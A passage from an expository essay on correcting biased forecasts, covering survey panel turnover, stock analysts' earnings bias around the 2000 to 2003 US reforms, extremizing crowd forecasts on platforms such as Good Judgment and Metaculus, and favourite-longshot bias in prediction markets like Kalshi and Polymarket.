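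How much this matters for a correction depends on whether forecasters differ in lasting ways. Engelberg and colleagues used the probabilities each person assigned to different ranges of inflation to calculate that person's central forecast and a measure of their uncertainty. Central forecasts made a year apart had a correlation of 0.48, which fell to 0.11 after four years. For uncertainty, the correlation was 0.59 after one year and still 0.55 after four. One forecaster never spread probability over more than three of the ten ranges, while another often used all ten.

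Turnover should therefore do more damage to a correction for overconfidence than to one that moves the central forecast up or down. The survey data support this. Engelberg and colleagues compared the people who answered two surveys a year apart with the whole panel, and found almost identical changes in the central forecast but different changes in uncertainty. In 1998–1999 and again in 2001–2002, the people who had answered both times became more certain, while the panel as a whole appeared to become less certain.

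This comparison of forecasters present on both dates is also the best check available to anyone who corrects a panel's forecasts. If those forecasters' errors have stayed the same but the error of the panel's average has shifted, the newcomers are the likely cause.

Engelberg and colleagues object that Capistrán and Timmermann give no reason why a correction fitted to past panels should work on future ones. Such a correction would need some stability in who joins and who leaves. Capistrán and Timmermann did find that, among people with at least ten forecasts, poor accuracy hardly predicted who would quit, and long-serving members were less likely to leave. That makes it less likely that the panel loses its worst members faster than others, but it doesn't show whether newcomers tend to err in the same direction as the people they replace. The Philadelphia Fed noted in early 2007 that new entrants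 were forecasting lower inflation than existing members.

### Stock analysts and the rules of 2000 to 2003

Banks and brokerage firms employ analysts who forecast the earnings of companies and advise clients whether to buy the shares. In the 1990s these forecasts were too high on average. Analysts needed good relations with company managers, who could give them private information. Many also worked for banks that earned fees from the same companies, and their pay could depend on those fees or on trading commissions. (Trading fees shape the incentives in prediction markets too.)

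American regulators acted against both motives. Regulation Fair Disclosure, in force from 23 October 2000, barred companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before the public. In July 2002 new stock exchange and broker rules barred banks from tying analysts' pay to investment banking. On 20 December 2002 regulators announced the Global Settlement, in which ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and keep research separate from investment banking. Two more banks joined in 2004.

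Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, measured the effect on 1.6 million annual earnings forecasts for 7,315 companies for fiscal years 1996 to 2006. They defined bias as forecast earnings per share minus actual earnings per share, as a percentage of the share price. The mean bias was 1.72% before October 2000, 1.97% between the two reforms, and 0.41% after the settlement. The median bias was negligible for fiscal years 2004 to 2006.

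The change was abrupt. Forecasts are most optimistic when the results are furthest away, so the fairest comparison is between forecasts made equally far ahead. In January 2002 the median forecast of companies' earnings for the year ending December 2003 was too high by 1.2% of the share price. In January 2003, a few weeks after the settlement, the median forecast for the year ending December 2004 was too low by 0.2%.

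### What the old correction would have done

Suppose an investor had fitted the simplest correction before October 2000, subtracting the mean bias of 1.72% of the share price from every forecast.

| Period | Bias of raw forecasts | Bias after the old correction |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2000 | +1.72 | 0 |
| October 2000 to December 2002 | +1.97 | +0.25 |
| After December 2002 | +0.41 | −1.31 |

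For a share priced at $100, the raw earnings forecasts after the settlement were 41 cents too high on average, and the corrected ones would have been $1.31 too low. The old correction still helped after Regulation Fair Disclosure but became harmful after the settlement. As with the crowds in the first section, the investor would have done better with no correction once the raw bias fell below half the size of the old correction, or 0.86% of the share price.

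Refitting would have helped only after a long delay, because a forecast of earnings 21 months ahead can't be checked until the company has reported. Suppose the investor refits every March, using the latest March forecasts whose outcomes are known, and subtracts their median bias. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri's monthly figures for companies whose fiscal year ends in December give these results:

| Forecasts made in | Latest forecasts that can be checked | Bias to subtract | Actual median bias | Bias after correction |
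|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | March 2001 | 2.6 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| March 2004 | March 2002 | 1.3 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| March 2005 | March 2003 | 0.0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

For two years, the investor would have made good forecasts worse with each refit. With a longer training window, the first error would have been smaller but the problem would have lasted longer. The average bias over all fiscal years from 1996 on was about 1.2 in March 2003 and still about 1.1 in March 2005. The investor's best warning was the news of the settlement, which came two years before the data.

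### Was it the rules?

Some of the fall in bias must come from the economic recovery. Average earnings rose from 0.9% of the share price in 2002 to 4.2% in 2004, and forecasts made just before a strong recovery will look modest whoever makes them. But 2000 and 2004 had similar economic growth (3.7% and 3.9%) and similar earnings (3.9% and 4.2% of the share price), and analysts had forecast earnings of 5.3% for 2000 and only 4.4% for 2004. The bias also stayed small in 2005 and 2006, when the recovery was no longer a surprise.

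Hovakimian and Saenyasiri also ran a regression that controlled for economic growth, company losses, the analysts' experience and a time trend, among other things. In that regression, the estimated fall in bias after Regulation Fair Disclosure was 0.24 percentage points. After the settlement, bias was an estimated 0.96 points lower than before either reform, compared with 1.31 points lower in the raw averages. If only these 0.96 points are permanent, the underlying bias is 0.76%, and the old correction turns it into −0.96%, which is still slightly worse than no correction.

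Analysts' optimism may also have been falling anyway. *Trends in analyst earnings forecast properties* (Ciccone, 2005) cites earlier studies that found a decline, which many researchers attributed to companies managing their reported earnings or guiding analysts towards forecasts the companies could beat. The time trend in the regression is meant to account for this, and the drop between January 2002 and January 2003 looks too sudden for a gradual trend.

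Forecasts improved equally at banks outside the settlement, which is harder to explain. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri point out that the new rules covered all analysts, and that analysts at small firms who hoped to move to a large one no longer gained by being optimistic. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2014) found in *US Analyst Regulation and the Earnings Forecast Bias around the World* that the bias also fell significantly across 40 other markets, which they interpreted as a spillover from the American settlement. But a worldwide recovery in profits would produce the same pattern.

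Evidence on stock recommendations separates the two explanations better, because recommendations can be compared between banks with and without a business interest in the company. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, found that analysts' bias towards companies their banks did business with fell substantially at the banks that had settled with regulators and persisted at the others. An economic recovery would not explain that difference. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2017) compared analysts in the United States and elsewhere whose banks were involved in mergers. Over the 180 days around the announcement, optimism fell more in the United States, though the evidence for the 90 days before it was mixed. So the new incentives probably affected behaviour, but the size of their effect on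 earnings forecasts remains uncertain.

The panel changed as well as the incentives. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures* cites evidence that unusually many top-ranked analysts left the profession after the settlement because banks had to change how they paid analysts. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri therefore repeated their analysis using only analysts who had covered the same company in all three periods, and again found that the bias had fallen, so departures can't account for the whole result.

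The cause matters less to someone who only wants a corrected forecast than to a regulator, because the old correction was harmful in 2004 either way. But it matters for the next recession. If the recovery caused most of the decline in optimism, the optimism would return, and an investor who had thrown the old correction away would want it back.

### After the settlement

Espahbodi, Espahbodi and Espahbodi (2015), in *Did Analyst Forecast Accuracy and Dispersion Improve after 2002*, followed analysts' forecasts from 1993 to 2013. Accuracy improved shortly after the rules but then declined significantly, and analysts came to disagree more. Espahbodi et al. blame this mainly on the quality of companies' financial reports. They measured the size of the errors, not their direction, so their results don't show whether the old optimism came back.

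For the largest companies, the direction of the bias has reversed. *Has Earnings Forecast Accuracy Improved in the AI Era* (2026) reports persistently pessimistic forecasts for S&P 500 companies between 2015 and 2025. A correction from the 1990s would lower forecasts that are already too low. This study and the 2010 one cover different companies, so they don't give a continuous record of the bias.

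The incentives changed again in December 2025, when the SEC (2025), the American securities regulator, agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, and a court approved. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, warned that this could corrupt research again. Robert Cook of FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, replied in *Time to Move On* that its rules already keep bankers away from analysts' pay and draft reports, and that they also cover more than 250 firms outside the settlement. If he is right, little will change. Any effect on the first forecasts for 2027 that analysts made under the new regime, in early 2026, will be visible only when companies report in early 2028.

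## Crowds on forecasting platforms: how far to push the average

Forecasting platforms ask hundreds or thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of events such as an election result or a ceasefire, then average the answers. Most questions resolve within months, so an analyst can fit a correction on one season's questions and test it on the next. The stock analysts' forecasts were too high, but a crowd's average is usually too close to 50%, even when each member's forecasts are sound.

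### Why the average of good forecasts is too timid

Suppose five forecasters start out with no idea whether an event will happen. Each finds a different piece of evidence in its favour and says 60%, which is odds of 3 to 2. Each forecast is reasonable, and the average is 60%. But someone who had all five pieces and knew they were independent would multiply even odds by 1.5 five times and get 7.6 to 1, or 88%.

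*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives forecasters' incomplete information as one of its reasons. Forecasters who know that they lack information sensibly stay nearer to 50% than they would with full information. On the log-odds scale, this amounts to multiplying the fully informed forecast by some fraction c, so the correction is a slope of 1/c. If c is one fifth, for example, the right slope is 5.

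Their other reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the best possible forecast is 90%, and two people miss it by the same distance in log-odds, one saying 98.5% and the other 55%. The average is 77%, because there is much less room above 90% than below it. Taking the median of a large crowd avoids this effect, and so does averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities, but neither helps with the missing information.

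The usual correction, extremizing, multiplies the log-odds of the crowd's average by a slope above 1, which is Platt scaling without an intercept. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, average the forecasters' log-odds and then apply the slope. They tested this on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts and argue that a formula with one parameter is hard to overfit.

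A crowd's average can be underconfident even when its individual members are not. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found that their volunteers were somewhat overconfident at every level of confidence. When volunteers said early in a question's life that they were 100% sure, they were right only about 70% of the time. The researchers still got their best results by pushing the averages closer to 0% or 100%. Baron and colleagues note that individual overconfidence works against the underconfidence of the average and could even reverse it. If so, training that corrects overconfidence should increase the slope a crowd needs, even as its members improve.

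### The best slope belongs to the crowd

Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led from the University of Pennsylvania that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some worked alone, some worked alone but saw the distribution of others' forecasts, and some discussed the questions in teams. Some also received about 45 minutes of training. After each season the top 2% became "superforecasters", who worked in their own teams from the second season on.

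*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) compared several ways of improving the average forecast in the project's first year, for independent forecasters, for those who saw others' forecasts and for teams. Pushing the average away from 50% helped most, and giving more weight to people with better test scores helped least. Ungar and colleagues used slopes between 3 and 4, which turn 70% into 93 to 97%, and warned that the same slope would not suit every problem. They wrote that there may be no reason to push the average at all if all forecasters give the same forecast.

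Baron and colleagues fitted slopes to 80 yes-or-no questions from that first year. For each question, they split the forecasters into two groups by how highly they rated their own expertise. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the more elaborate average the project had by its fourth season. This average ignored older forecasts and gave the most accurate forecaster 13 to 16 times the weight of a typical one.

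| Crowd | Kind of average | Fitted slope | A 70% average becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, lower self-rated expertise | Mean | 3.08 | 93% |
| First year, lower self-rated expertise | Median | 2.34 | 88% |
| First year, higher self-rated expertise | Mean | 2.43 | 89% |
| First year, higher self-rated expertise | Median | 1.78 | 82% |
| Regular teams, fitted on the first three seasons | Weighted mean of recent forecasts | 1.50 | 78% |
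| Superforecaster teams, fitted on the first three seasons | Weighted mean of recent forecasts | 1.32 | 75% |

The pattern fits the theory that people who think they know more forecast less cautiously, so their average needs a smaller push. The same applies to teams, whose members have already shared much of their information. The slope also depends on how the analyst averages, as the gap between the mean and the median shows, so the drop from about 3 to 1.5 doesn't measure how much the crowd changed. Weighting skilled forecasters heavily and dropping old forecasts probably makes an average more extreme before any slope is applied.

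Gains were larger where the slopes were larger. The best slope lowered the Brier score of the mean by 29% for people with less self-rated expertise and by 21% for the others. The self-rated experts' average was more accurate before correction but less accurate once both groups were corrected. Baron and colleagues fitted and scored the slopes on the same questions, so these gains are in hindsight.

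The slopes are also less certain than they look. When Baron and colleagues left out one question at a time and refitted, the slope of 2.43 varied with a standard deviation of only 0.05. But two fits that share all but one of their questions are bound to be similar. The jackknife, the standard formula for this kind of check, multiplies the standard deviation by roughly the square root of the number of questions, here about 9. That gives a standard error of about 0.45 for the slope of 2.43 and about 0.8 for the slope of 3.08. One season of 80 questions is enough to show that a crowd's average needs a strong push, but not to reliably distinguish a slope of 2.4 from one of 3.

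Part of the noise comes from the questions. Some had such surprising outcomes that the best slope for them alone would have been negative, while for others it would have been enormous. Some topics also need less correction than others. Ungar and colleagues give the example of exchange rates, which experts predict no better than an average reader of the *Wall Street Journal*, so there is little scattered knowledge for the crowd to combine. A rigged election in a little-known country is the opposite case, since somebody knows the answer but most people don't. A platform that moved from foreign elections to currencies would need a smaller slope even if every forecaster stayed.

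AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* likewise reports that the project adjusted how far it pushed the average according to the diversity and sophistication of each pool of forecasters. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared the project's polls with its prediction markets, in which people trade contracts on the outcome, over two seasons and 261 events. The market prices beat the simple average of the polls in both seasons, but the team polls beat the markets once the researchers had weighted and recalibrated the forecasts.

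### A slope carried into the next season

Before each new season, the project refitted its slope on all previous seasons and applied it to questions nobody had yet answered. The fourth season therefore tested an old correction on a changed crowd, since 62% of that season's regular forecasters were new to the project. Turnover was much lower in the second season, when 86% of participants were returning.

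The slope of 1.5 for regular teams seems to have remained suitable after the change. Atanasov and colleagues split the Brier score into parts and found a calibration error of 0.008 for the regular team polls and 0.009 for the superforecaster polls, out of total scores of 0.25 and 0.18. The project's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the scale used in the earlier examples. Almost all of the difference between the two crowds was in discrimination, which a slope can't change.

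A better-documented case is a market that the project opened in the fourth season for 122 superforecasters who had never traded together. Most had qualified in the project's regular markets, and others came from the polls. Atanasov and colleagues compared three slopes on the market's prices over 136 questions.

| Slope applied to the market price | Where it came from | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
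| 1.00 | No correction | 0.173 |
| 1.32 | Third-season market prices, and the superforecaster polls | 0.161 |
| 1.75 | Best fit to the fourth season, in hindsight | 0.158 |

The old slope was out of date, but it still gave 80% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Being off by 0.43 worsened scores very little, because scores barely change near the best slope.

The direction of the miss is odd, since superforecasters in teams needed less correction than regular forecasters, while superforecasters in a market needed more than an ordinary market had the season before. The market's design may explain it. Traders bought from and sold to a program that set the price by a formula:

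log-odds of the price = (yes shares sold − no shares sold) / b

The project fixed b at 250 for every question and market, so buying 100 shares always moved a price of 50% to about 60%. A crowd of 122 people, less than a third the size of the regular market, may not have bought enough shares to move prices as far as their beliefs warranted. In this formula, a slope of 1.75 has the same effect as lowering b to 143 while keeping the trades the same. But as Atanasov and colleagues point out, nobody can know how people would have traded under a different b. The gap between 1.32 and 1.75 could also be partly chance, because a single season gives only a rough estimate of a slope.

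### A slope that no crowd supplied

One way to avoid refitting is to choose a slope without any data. The computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden asked which fixed slope gives the best guaranteed result when the analyst knows the prior (the forecast one would make before hearing from anybody) but not how the forecasters' information overlaps. The best slope depends only on the number of forecasters. It rises as the crowd grows and levels off at √3, or about 1.73.

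The right factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If they have all read the same newspaper, their average already contains everything they know, and the right factor is 1. If each of n forecasters holds a separate piece of evidence, as in the example of the five, the right factor is n. No single factor suits both crowds, so √3 is a compromise that limits the error in the worst case.

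The guarantee needs one assumption, roughly that each forecaster's information adds less the more of the others' information one already has. This can fail. Suppose two coins have been tossed, each of two forecasters has seen a different one, and the question is whether the coins match. Both forecasters say 50%, although together they know the answer, and pushing their average away from 50% can't recover it.

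Because nobody fitted √3 to a crowd, the crowd's departure can't make it out of date. The price is that it may be wrong from the first day. Its error depends on the current crowd's correct slope, and the Good Judgment figures give an idea of the range:

- For the first-year forecasters with a slope of 3.08, √3 turns a 70% average into 81% when 93% would be right. That is a big improvement on 70%, though well short of a fitted slope.
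- For the regular teams, with a slope of 1.5, it overshoots by three points, against an error of eight points with no correction.
- For the superforecaster teams, with a slope of 1.32, it overshoots by six points, and doing nothing would have been very slightly better.

In hindsight, √3 would have been almost exactly the best slope for the superforecaster market, and better than the slope fitted to the previous season. That is one lucky case, but it shows that a fixed rule can beat one fitted to few questions.

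The theorem's guarantee is for ordinary averages that are pushed away from the prior and scored by squared error. Analysts often use the number 1.73 as a slope on log-odds instead, pushing away from 50%, as *AIA Forecaster* did with forecasts from language models. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover that use.

### The dispute over Metaculus

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can forecast and see the community's forecast. Jaime Sevilla, who writes about forecasting methods, proposed pooling such forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging log-odds. The choice matters most for unlikely events. If one person says 10% and another says 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%, and it would barely change if the second person had said 1%. Pooling the odds gives about 1%. If a report triples everyone's odds, it also triples the pooled odds, which is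 not generally true of the ordinary average.

Extremizing the pooled odds was more contentious. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla reported that extremizing had done well on geopolitical questions, but cautioned that a fitted slope gives the analyst an extra parameter to adjust. Sevilla's critics raised the same doubt about Metaculus. The community had a history of underconfidence, so a slope above 1 was bound to look good on the old questions. One critic ran a fairer test, fitting the slope on the latest 100 resolved questions and applying it to the next one. Over roughly the last 200 questions, this method, the plain pooled odds and the median were practically indistinguishable. The extremized forecasts were marginally ahead, but the critic would not have given them a 70% chance of winning over the next 100 questions, and offered to bet on it.

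Two hundred questions are too few to show whether the community still needed a weak push. The timid crowd in the first section, with a correct slope of 1.73, gained about 0.013 per question from its correction (on the 0 to 1 scale). Luck with the outcomes makes the average over 200 questions vary by about 0.006, so a gain as large as that crowd's would probably have shown up. But if the correct slope is 1.2, the expected gain is only about 0.001, and it would take around 2,600 questions to distinguish it clearly from chance. The test therefore suggests that the community no longer needed a strong push, and if it still needed a weak one, there was little to gain.

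The two sides also disagreed about whether last year's underconfidence predicts this year's. A defender of extremizing argued that a community's confidence should change gradually, so recent questions are a good guide to the next few. The critic found this the other side's most persuasive argument. The community had taken about five years to reduce its underconfidence, and removing the rest might take another five. But unlike weather models, forecasters on a public platform can see their own error statistics. If they reacted to their published track record at once, the error would become unpredictable, and a correction fitted to it would be wrong as soon as it was ready.

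The critic's other objection was that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see each other's forecasts. Suppose the five forecasters from the first example could do so, and knew that the evidence behind each forecast was independent. All five would move to 88%, so the average would be 88% and the right slope would be 1. An analyst who kept the old slope of 5 would turn 88% into more than 99.99%. Real forecasters take in others' views only partly, so the right slope lies between 1 and 5. In the Good Judgment Project, people who saw the distribution of others' forecasts were individually more accurate than those who did not, which suggests that they used it.

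A change in how a platform computes its average can have a similar effect. Hassoun (2026), in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, describes how Metaculus forecasts arrive in bursts after news and proposes giving more weight to forecasts made since opinion last shifted. An average that still includes forecasts from before the news lags behind events, so it is often not extreme enough. A slope fitted to that average would partly correct for the lag, and would probably be too large once the platform began giving old forecasts less weight.

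### Pushing away from the wrong point

All these slopes push forecasts away from 50%. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs*, warn that this backfires when forecasters share a biased starting point. Suppose everyone starts out believing that an event has a 70% chance, perhaps because they read the same article. Each then finds some private evidence, mostly against the event happening, and the average falls to 60%. Combining this evidence properly should take the forecast below 60%. A slope of 1.73 applied in the usual way raises the average to 67%. Applied to the distance from 70% instead, the same slope lowers it to 52%.

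With enough past questions, an analyst can estimate the starting point from the record. Peker and Wilkening cite work by Lichtendahl and colleagues that does this, and that often pulls the average inwards instead of pushing it out. But a record describes past crowds and questions, and Peker and Wilkening wanted a method that works on a single new question. So they ask each forecaster for a forecast and a guess at the average forecast of the others.

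The guess reveals the shared starting point because of how people reason about each other. A forecaster with strong private evidence expects the others, who lack it, to be closer to the starting point. One with no private evidence has no reason to expect the others to differ on average, so the two numbers coincide. Suppose people who forecast 50% expect the others to average 62%, and people who forecast 80% expect 74%. The line through these two points is

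expected average of others = 42 + 0.4 × own forecast

and the two numbers are equal at 70%, which is the estimated starting point.

Peker and Wilkening tested the method on general knowledge questions, sports and the prices of works of art. Its forecasts were generally better calibrated than those of several other methods that also ask people about others' forecasts. Their theory assumes that all forecasters share one starting point and that their private evidence is independent. On a site like Metaculus, asking forecasters what others will predict would reveal little, because they can look up the community's view instead of guessing it.

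The starting point in this method is always current because it comes from the same people and the same question as the forecast, but the slope can be out of date. Peker and Wilkening used slopes in the range that Baron and colleagues had suggested, based on data from volunteers who answered questions about world politics in 2011 and 2012.

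## Prediction markets: new traders, new fees and new kinds of contract

People read the price of a prediction market contract as the probability of the event. Traders stake their own money and can profit by trading against errors. Prices still contain a regular error, which researchers described in horse racing as early as the 1940s. A correction is easy to fit, but the markets keep changing. Kalshi, the first prediction market with a federal licence in the United States, opened in 2021, added sports in early 2025 and began charging a second group of traders a few months later.

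### From a price to a probability

Kalshi's contracts pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from 7 May 2025, when people could bet on whether American consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A "Yes" contract cost 32 cents and a "No" contract cost 72 cents. The last trade in Yes had been at 28 cents, so Kalshi's website showed 28%. The 4-cent gap between 28 and 32 cents exists because there are two ways to trade. A taker accepts an offer that is already posted, here 32 cents for Yes. A maker posts an offer, say 30 cents for Yes, and waits for somebody to accept it, which may never happen.

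If a 60-cent contract pays out 70% of the time, buyers gain 10 cents on average, and their buying should push the price up towards 70 cents. But the price can stop short of 70 cents even when traders judge the odds well. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, by Page and Clemen, builds on an older result that shows why. Suppose all traders have the same amount of money and bet it on whichever side they think is underpriced, and their estimates of the probability are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, with an average of 80%. At a price of 80 cents, half the money would go into Yes contracts at 80 cents each and half into No contracts at 20 cents each, so traders would try to buy four times as many No contracts as Yes contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the price has to fall until the numbers are equal, at about 71 cents. If the estimates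 ranged only from 78% to 82%, the price would settle at about 79 cents, because the gap between the price and the average estimate shrinks when traders disagree less.

The result resembles the favourite–longshot bias, in which cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply and expensive ones more often. In an example from Bürgi and colleagues, a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses the buyer 40% of the stake on average, while a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gains about 3%. Correcting these prices on the log-odds scale takes slopes of about 1.2 and 1.3. The errors matter little to someone who only wants a probability, since being two or three points off adds less than 0.001 to the Brier score. Errors in the middle of the range can be much larger in points, and correcting them can help most.

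### Money that earns no interest

Someone who buys a contract on next year's election can't use their money until the election, and in the simplest kind of market the money earns nothing in the meantime. Page and Clemen show that this alone can push prices towards 50 cents.

Suppose traders value a dollar paid in a year at 91 cents today (1 ÷ 1.1). At a price of 80 cents, Yes is worth buying only for people who put its probability above 88% (80 × 1.1). No costs 20 cents, so it is worth buying only for people who put its probability above 22%, and therefore that of Yes below 78%. Everyone between 78% and 88% stays out. This range extends eight points above the price but only two below it, so when beliefs cluster around one value, the market loses more buyers than sellers and the price falls. For cheap contracts, the effect is reversed and the price rises.

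They tested this on 512,612 trades in 1,787 contracts on the exchange Intrade, nearly all of which ran for a month or more. Contracts at 20 cents won about 15% of the time and contracts at 80 cents about 87%. The bias was stronger when the outcome was more than 100 days away, as the theory predicts. It was also much stronger for politics, where the figures were 11% and 93%, and unpaid interest doesn't explain the difference.

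If the bias arises because traders earn no interest on their money, paying interest should shrink it, and a correction fitted before the change would then be too strong. Intrade paid bank interest on balances over $20,000, yet the bias remained. Page and Clemen suggest the rate may have been too low. Traders who expect to make 2% on every trade give up far more than bank interest when they lock money away for a year, and people who enjoy betting want their money back to bet again.

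Polymarket, a large exchange where people trade through cryptocurrency wallets, provides a second test because traders in some of its events can share collateral across contracts. In an election with three candidates, creating a Yes and a No contract for each one normally ties up $3, but sharing reduces this to $1 because exactly one candidate can win. If locked-up money kept longshots overpriced, buyers of longshots should lose less in these events. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that they lost more than in other events, 7.8% against 5.9% with contracts weighted equally and 25.8% against 9.8% with dollars weighted equally. The comparison is between different events, so it doesn't show that sharing collateral makes the bias worse.

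Interest also can't explain the bias over a few hours, yet on Kalshi the bias was about as strong on a contract's last day as ten days earlier. Interest probably does matter over months. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted Platt scaling to Kalshi prices and found that the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month ahead. If an exchange began to pay a good rate on all balances, corrections for distant events would therefore become too strong, while those for tomorrow's events would stay about right.

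### Makers, takers and their fees

Bürgi and colleagues looked for the cause in the beliefs of makers and takers. They collected daily prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using at most the last ten days before each contract closed. This gave 313,972 prices, counting both the Yes and the No side. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while contracts bought above 50 cents had slightly positive returns.

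Takers lost 31.5% on the average contract and makers lost 9.6%. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%. Both groups can lose this much, even though traders only pass money to each other before fees, because these averages count a 5-cent contract as much as a 95-cent one. Kalshi records which side was the taker, so the researchers did not have to guess it from price movements, as is often necessary in studies of stock markets.

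To explain the pattern, they built a model in which people disagree about each probability. Those with the strongest views accept the posted price at once, and those with milder views post an offer and hope for a better deal, so takers overpay more than makers. Disagreement alone did not fit the data, because makers would then earn their best returns on cheap contracts, and in fact they lost money on them. The model fitted once the average belief was also slightly wrong:

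average belief = true probability + 0.09 × (50% − true probability)

For an event with a true probability of 5%, the average trader puts it at 9%. The best-fitting values of the multiplier all lay between 0.06 and 0.12. In this account the bias depends on who is trading, so a correction should go out of date when better-informed people arrive. Bürgi and colleagues give three reasons why professionals had not traded the bias away. The markets were small, with a median of $8,982 staked per contract. Returns were risky, with a standard deviation of 33% on the contracts that were profitable for makers. Perhaps nobody had noticed the bias, in which case publishing the finding might end it.

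More trading may not be enough to remove the bias. On Kalshi, the bias was largest in the fifth of contracts with the least trading, but more trading made no difference among the rest. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found longshot losses of 28.7% in the markets with the most earlier trading, against 4 to 7% in the others. Their data covered 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026.

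The gap between makers and takers exists on both exchanges, but its size depends heavily on how the analyst counts:

| Purchases | Makers | Takers |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, all prices, every contract price counted equally | −9.6% | −31.5% |
| Polymarket, below 10 cents, every contract counted equally | −3.5% | −31.2% |
| Polymarket, below 10 cents, every dollar counted equally | −17.6% | −22.2% |
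| Polymarket, 90 cents or more, every contract counted equally | +0.6% | −0.5% |
| Polymarket, 90 cents or more, every dollar counted equally | +0.8% | +0.9% |

Occasional buyers of longshots overpay about as much as regular ones, so a correction for this bias might still work if the regulars left. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked accounts each month by how strongly they had favoured longshots over the previous six months. The top tenth made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, and 30% of its members were still in the top tenth six months later. They lost 22.0% on their longshot purchases, while everyone else lost 20.3%.

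Fees also changed. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged takers 7 cents × price × (1 − price) per contract, with the price in dollars, and charged makers nothing. The fee was 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and a third of a cent, or 6.7% of the price, on a 5-cent contract. Kalshi then began to charge makers too, so Bürgi and colleagues ended their sample there. A maker fee makes it less profitable to sell overpriced longshots, which might make the bias larger. Le's data include eight months under the new fees, but Le pools them with the earlier years, so the results don't show whether the bias changed.

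Comparisons between markets suggest that fees have little effect on bias. Le calculated an average taker fee of about 1.2 to 1.3 cents per contract in every topic, so fees can't explain why prices are much more biased in some topics than in others. When every contract counts equally, longshots on Polymarket lost 5.2% in markets without a reported fee and 13.0% in markets with one. When every dollar counts equally, they lost 20.8% without a fee and gained 10.0% with one.

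### Different topics need different corrections

Le had records of 64.7 million Kalshi trades and 288.7 million Polymarket trades up to the end of 2025, and fitted a separate slope and intercept for each combination of topic, time to closing and trade size. The table gives some of the Kalshi slopes. A slope of 1 means no correction if the intercept is near zero.

| Topic | Last hour | 12–24 hours before closing | 2–7 days | Over a month |
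|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Political prices are too close to 50 cents at almost every stage. A 70-cent political contract a few days before closing corresponds to a probability of about 83%, and a 70-cent sports contract to about 71%. Prices for tomorrow's weather are too extreme, so moving them further from 50 cents would make them less accurate. Le suggests that strongly opposed convictions keep political prices too close to 50 cents, which fits the example of the evenly spread estimates. Le also suggests that weather traders overreact to the latest forecast.

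Political prices seem to have needed a similar correction for a long time. Intrade's political figures from 2002 to 2007 correspond to slopes of about 1.5 to 1.8, and Kalshi's slope for political contracts more than a month from closing is 1.73. But Polymarket's slope for such contracts is only 1.08. Applying Kalshi's correction to a Polymarket price of 70% would give 81%, when about 71% would be right. Closer to the event, Polymarket's political prices also need a large correction, and their slope averages 1.45 across all the periods Le considered reliable.

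The size of the trade matters too, at least for politics on Kalshi. The slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts. In sports the two slopes were almost identical, and on Polymarket the difference could have been due to chance. A political market on Kalshi that attracted bigger traders would have needed a stronger correction, although in theory large traders should know more and make prices more accurate.

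Two studies of the same exchange seem to disagree about politics, probably largely because they weight the data differently. Le found that politics was by far the worst-calibrated topic, while Bürgi and colleagues found in their regressions that the political bias was among the smallest and was not statistically significant. Bürgi and colleagues counted each contract once a day, whatever its volume. Le gave larger trades more weight when estimating slopes, and the slopes for politics averaged about 0.33 lower when every trade counted equally.

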